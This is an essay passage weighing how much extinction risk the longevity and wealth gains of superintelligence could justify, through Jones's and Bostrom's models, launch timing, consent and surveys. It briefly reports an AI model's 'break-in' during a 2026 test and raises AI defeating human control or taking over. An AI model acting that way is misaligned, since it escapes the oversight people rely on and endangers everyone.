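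Defeating ageing is the hardest case to judge, because nobody knows what it would take. The steps researchers can describe now don't obviously need an AI agent. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences used a small specialised model to redesign proteins for cell reprogramming, building ageing clocks is a prediction problem, and people run the trials. Amodei, however, thinks the largest gains need an AI agent that works as a "virtual biologist".

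The earlier example of a drug that needs four years of thinking and six of trials gives a rough estimate of the delay from doing without agents. If tools halved the thinking, the drug would arrive after eight years, and if agents made the thinking almost instant, it would arrive after six. Over four rounds of treatment, each building on the last, doing without agents would mean waiting about eight years longer. A healthy 40-year-old could probably wait that long, but many 80-year-olds would die first. The difference would be much larger if agents also found ways to shorten the trials. A predictor might find some of those ways too, but nobody has yet built one powerful enough to test this.

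## How much risk would the gains justify?

A risk cut-off is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still justified under a given model. Published models of advanced AI give cut-offs from almost zero to more than 97%. Most of that spread comes from different choices about what counts as a gain, whose gains count, and what would happen without the technology, and little of it comes from disagreement about AI.

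### Wealth against survival

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links model, treats advanced AI as a single gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). With some probability, everyone dies as soon as people start using it. Otherwise, consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones asks how high that probability could be before a government that cares about total welfare should refuse the gamble.

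The answer depends partly on what a year of life is worth. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

It also depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion (γ). If γ is 2, the welfare from a year in which someone consumes *c* is

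*u*(*c*) = *ū* − 1/*c*,

where *c* = 1 is today's average, *ū* is a constant, and being dead counts as zero. At today's average, a little extra consumption adds welfare at a rate of 1, so a year is worth six years' consumption only if *ū* − 1 = 6. That makes *ū* equal to 7. A year at today's standard of living then has a value of 6, and a year of unlimited wealth has a value of 7.

Jones adds up all future years, each of which counts about 2% less than the one before. Half of that is mortality of 1% a year, and the other half is discounting. If years lose value at rate *d* and consumption grows at rate *g*, the total is

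7/*d* − 1/(*d* + *g*).

Without AI, this comes to 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325, and with AI, to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest tolerable risk of extinction is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

If AI also halves mortality, life expectancy in this model doubles from 100 years to 200. Future years then lose value at only 1.5% a year, so the total rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%.

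| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Half the mortality, growth still 2% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Half the mortality and 10% growth | 57% | 29% | 27% |

(The row for lower mortality alone follows from Jones's equation but isn't in his paper.)

### Why longer life moves the answer more

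With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, which would not justify much risk. Extra years of life have no such limit, because a person's hundredth year can be as good as the fiftieth. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units". If AI reduced mortality by only a tenth, on top of faster growth, the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk would double to nearly 10%.

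If AI only extends lives, the cut-off is also nearly the same at every level of risk aversion in the table, whereas it ranges from 2% to 35% if AI only speeds up growth. So someone deciding how much risk to accept should care more about whether AI will extend lives than about how rich it will make people.

Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, his equation implies that someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 10% risk for faster growth, and someone who consumes twice the average only 2.4%. But the formula doesn't work for people who consume far less. It implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. That includes billions of people, most of whom would disagree that their lives are worse than death. The 4.9% figure therefore applies to rich countries.

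The model also gives odd results when the distant future counts for more. If AI brings only wealth, the cut-off falls towards zero, because the gamble risks an almost endless future for a limited gain. If AI also halves mortality, the cut-off rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. The second result assumes that people would never find another way to halve mortality. That is very hard to believe over thousands of years, so I would put no weight on this result.

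### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of wealth. He takes a person-affecting view, meaning an evaluation that counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

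(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the cut-off would be 33%.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the popular comparison with Russian roulette because refusing the operation would also eventually be fatal.

His general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching at once pays if

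*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the mortality hazards before and after superintelligence, here 1/40 and 1/1,400, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year before and after. If life became twice as good, the 97% would rise to 98.6% and the 33% to 67%.

Bostrom's 97%, like Jones's 29%, assumes that AI will greatly extend people's lives if it doesn't kill them, but the biology doesn't guarantee this. Bostrom's cut-off stays high even if such an extension is unlikely. If a successful launch has a 90% chance of adding nothing to anyone's life and a 10% chance of bringing the full 1,400 years, the average is 176 years and the cut-off is still 77%. This is a reason to distrust the method, because simply adding up years lets a gain this large outweigh almost any doubt about whether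 it is possible.

Bostrom deals with part of this problem by discounting. If each future year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so the cut-off drops from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to 72%.

He then adds risk aversion about length of life, which is separate from Jones's risk aversion about wealth. Following studies in health economics, he makes the welfare from a life of *x* discounted years proportional to *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, so later years add less than earlier ones. This lowers the 72% to about 61%. This risk aversion is quite mild. Ignoring discounting, a person with these preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining years. Bostrom remarks that few people would take such a bet on a coin flip, and many would probably refuse it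 at much better odds.

### When to launch

People don't have to choose between now and never, since they could wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of extinction falls by a fixed share each year. Waiting lowers that risk, but some people die in the meantime. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, his model implies that the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

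(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

The table shows the best waiting times without discounting. Its last column gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. If the risk is already below that level, people should launch at once.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Launch at a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 69% |
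| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

(Bostrom's paper also gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives about 31.)

The longest waits are justified when the risk starts high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves at all. Discounting lengthens the waits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years, and a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of none.

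The waiting times seem moderate, but the risks in the last column do not. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's basic timing model still carries a 19% risk of killing everyone.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research will probably speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study it directly and use it to help them. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

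In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that point. Sometimes it's worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach the more productive one. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

He also considers testing. In his model, researchers test the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 95% risk nearly always fails, but one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very risky system but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the decision, because people can launch early after good results and late after bad ones instead of fixing a date in advance. This last point seems right whatever one thinks of the rest of the model.

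The events of 2026 give some support to the idea of a late burst of progress. Anthropic learned how reckless Claude Mythos 5 could be by rerunning its break-in on the model, which nobody could have done before the model existed. But the break-in happened during a test, whereas Bostrom's calculations place all the danger at launch and so treat studying a finished system as safe. A system that could defeat human control might do so during the pause.

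Companies may also be unable to pause for long enough. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement between competitors, and racing to AGI beforehand is a poor way to prepare for that agreement.

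Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might discredit later calls for caution. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, and chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden leap when it ended. A ban strict enough to work might become permanent. These are all plausible, but his calculations leave out both these risks and the corresponding harms of hurrying.

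### What would happen without superintelligence

Jones measures the gains from AI against a world in which mortality never falls, and so does Bostrom's simplest model. If slower, safer research would eventually produce the same treatments, superintelligence only makes them available sooner, and the gain is much smaller.

The earlier estimate of four rounds of ageing treatments gives a sense of the difference. Doing without AI agents delayed the last round by about eight years. At today's death rate, roughly 6% of the people now alive would die in eight years. If everyone else got the same treatments and the same long lives, avoiding the delay would justify an extra extinction risk of about 6%, not 97%. (If the safer tools never produced the treatments, the higher figure would return.)

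Bostrom accepts the principle. He says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without AGI, they might reasonably wait 50 years to launch it, because they would decline about as much in that time as people now do in ten years. But he doesn't estimate how likely that scenario is, although he models safety progress in great detail. When readers raised the point, he agreed that better longevity medicine would justify longer waits, but said that progress so far had been slow. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late, but which is equally a reason to use narrow AI to work on ageing first.

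### Old and young

Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die during a short delay before launch. He quotes 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. But the model assumes a constant hazard of one in 40, so 2.5% die each year, more than three times as many. An average of 40 remaining years is realistic, but the model makes a 20-year-old as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old. Real deaths mostly come later, so fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies.

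The table applies the launch rule to other hazards, assuming that safety improves by 10% a year. The figures for individuals use the annual risks of death from the earlier discussion of ageing.

| Whose losses count | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch at a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% |
| Everyone alive, at the actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% |
| An 80-year-old | 4% | 27% |
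| A 50-year-old | 0.3% | 2% |
| Humanity as a whole, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year | 0.1% | 1% |

With the actual death rate, a starting risk of 20% justifies waiting about ten years instead of eight months. This estimate allows for the death rate rising somewhat as the people now alive grow older. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually short therefore depends heavily on an assumption he made for simplicity.

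Old and young people also have conflicting interests, even if they agree on all the facts and care only about their own survival. The 80-year-old in the table should accept more than ten times as much risk from a launch as the 50-year-old should. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so an early launch would expose that person to danger now for benefits that start decades later.

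Bostrom thinks this conflict should lead to earlier launches than an unweighted average would imply. Many people believe society should give extra weight to those who are worst off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them priority shortens the delay. An opposing view is that someone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, so the young deserve more protection.

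He rejects that view, partly because of a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but not that they would gamble it. Their reluctance to trade it away makes it doubtful that they'd accept a 27% chance of immediate death. Many would also be putting their grandchildren's lives at risk. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because younger people care about their parents too.

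### Future generations

An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future. Bostrom was its best-known advocate in debates about technology. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* first argues that every year of delay in settling space wastes the resources for an enormous number of lives, but concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of it, so reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth the delay. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a stronger claim Bostrom made in 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

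On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. The last row of the table covers the case where superintelligence would remove those other dangers. In that case, people should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%.

Counting future people even modestly changes the answer a lot. Suppose future generations would enjoy 10,000 years of life for each person alive today, whether or not AI extends lives. Adding these years to both sides of Bostrom's simplest comparison lowers the cut-off from 97% to 12%. With 100,000 years per person, it falls to 1.3%.

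The impersonal view also has the uncomfortable consequence that the deaths of everyone now alive would hardly affect the calculation. If the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> people, today's eight billion are less than a millionth of the total. Many philosophers also deny that bringing a happy person into existence benefits that person. On their view, nobody is worse off for never having existed, while someone who dies of cancer because a cure came late has lost a great deal.

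But the person-affecting view fails when applied to the past. It would have justified an earlier generation in running an experiment that they believed offered a small chance of very long lives and a large chance of extinction, and few people today would say that generation would have been right. The comparison with surgery fails for the same reason. Each patient will die without the operation, but humanity survives the deaths of its members because people have children.

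Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his views about AI, objects to Bostrom's publishing this half of the analysis alone. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. He expects readers to conclude that the world should hurry, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

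Other readers have made similar complaints, and Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that it's useful to examine one part at a time. He also argues that governments care far more about living citizens than about all the people who might ever exist, so the view is closer to real politics than its critics admit. He concedes that people may well quote the paper without its conditions.

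Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and the paper's title includes the words "existing people". Bostrom's point about governments is weaker than it sounds. Voters may give little weight to the distant future and still regard the end of humanity as much worse than their own deaths. A view that gives extinction no extra weight doesn't describe them well.

### Many deaths and the death of everyone

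Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Either way, each person faces a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two aren't equivalent, and says this view would lower the cut-offs.

One reader of Bostrom's paper illustrated the problem with a hypothetical technology that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 more years of life. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the technology passes Bostrom's simplest test, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. A 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse, because in the first scenario the surviving 3% could rebuild.

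Bostrom answered that the test identifies only when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. These replies are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that the calculation leaves out. If such considerations can count against the lottery, there's no obvious reason to exclude those that count against gambling with everyone's lives.

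People's intuitions about extinction depend on the future they imagine humanity would otherwise have. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, only about a quarter of participants thought that the step from 80% of people dying to everybody dying was worse than the step from nobody dying to 80% dying. When the researchers asked participants to imagine that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future, about three quarters thought so.

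The models also omit outcomes between long life and death. If AI systems took over but let people live, those people could have long lives with no say in how they spent them. Bostrom argues that because a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, we can tolerate a higher probability of a badly aligned system. Survival does raise life expectancy, but the possibility of a world that some people would consider worse than death should lower the acceptable probability. Years of life also can't measure the loss from gradual disempowerment.

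### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation and bears the risk alone, whereas a few companies or governments would decide whether eight billion people take the risk of superintelligence. Häggström thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, because requiring it would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent" and calls this elitist.

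Bostrom replied to readers with the same worry that anyone can analyse a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds before the patient decides. He also expects that the real decision won't be made through the most legitimate process, so it's worth knowing which decision to push for. The first point is convincing. The second makes it sound too late to require consent, although governments could still do so.

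Requiring consent also raises a problem for a pause. A dying 80-year-old who wants to take the risk hasn't agreed to wait, and a majority that votes for delay imposes it on her. Supporters of a pause can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On this view, a company whose AI kills people has killed them, but people who die of Alzheimer's during a pause are killed by the disease. The distinction is common in law and medicine, but it's less clear when a government forbids someone else from developing a cure.

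Even so, a launch risks extinction, which would be a greater harm than a pause and which nobody could reverse. Voters who regret a pause can end it, though lives will have been lost because of it. This seems a good reason to ask for broader agreement before a launch than before a pause.

### What experts expect

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate, from the same year, of a 20% chance of catastrophe.

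Forecasters without a background in AI have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%.

More recent evidence suggests that concern is widespread but not always well informed. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

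These figures all predate the incidents and mathematical results of 2026, so they reflect what experts thought before then. They also come only from people who chose to answer, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the responses. The figures are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

The mean matters more than the median here because expected welfare depends on the average probability. A 9% risk is too high for Jones if AI brings only wealth, but easily low enough if it halves mortality. It is also far below both of Bostrom's simple cut-offs. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's timing model is to launch at once. The best wait becomes about four years with the actual death rate, and about 21 years under the impersonal view. People who agree on the 9% risk could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to launch today or in the 2040s.

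Nobody knows how fast safety improves. Newer Claude models behaved less harmfully than Mythos 5 in one recreated exercise, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on alignment. Researchers can't get a trustworthy date from these calculations until they can measure the risk well enough to see whether it's falling.

### What the public wants

Most people seem to want more caution than the person-affecting models recommend. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so its choice of questions may have favoured that result. But in results published in 2025 by the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, 17% of American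 adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

Neither poll asked how much risk people would accept in exchange for a much longer life. Häggström expects that most would find even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse absurdly high. He gives no data for this, but some evidence suggests that a much longer life appeals to people less than Bostrom assumes. When Pew asked Americans in 2013 about treatments that would let them live to 120, 56% said they wouldn't want them. Some probably imagined decades of frailty, and might answer differently if the treatments also gave them the body of a 20-year-old.

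Governments might accept a high risk even if no calculation of the gains supported it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". If a government believes its competitor will launch anyway, it can no longer protect its citizens from the risk by holding back, so it may go ahead at odds it would never have chosen alone.
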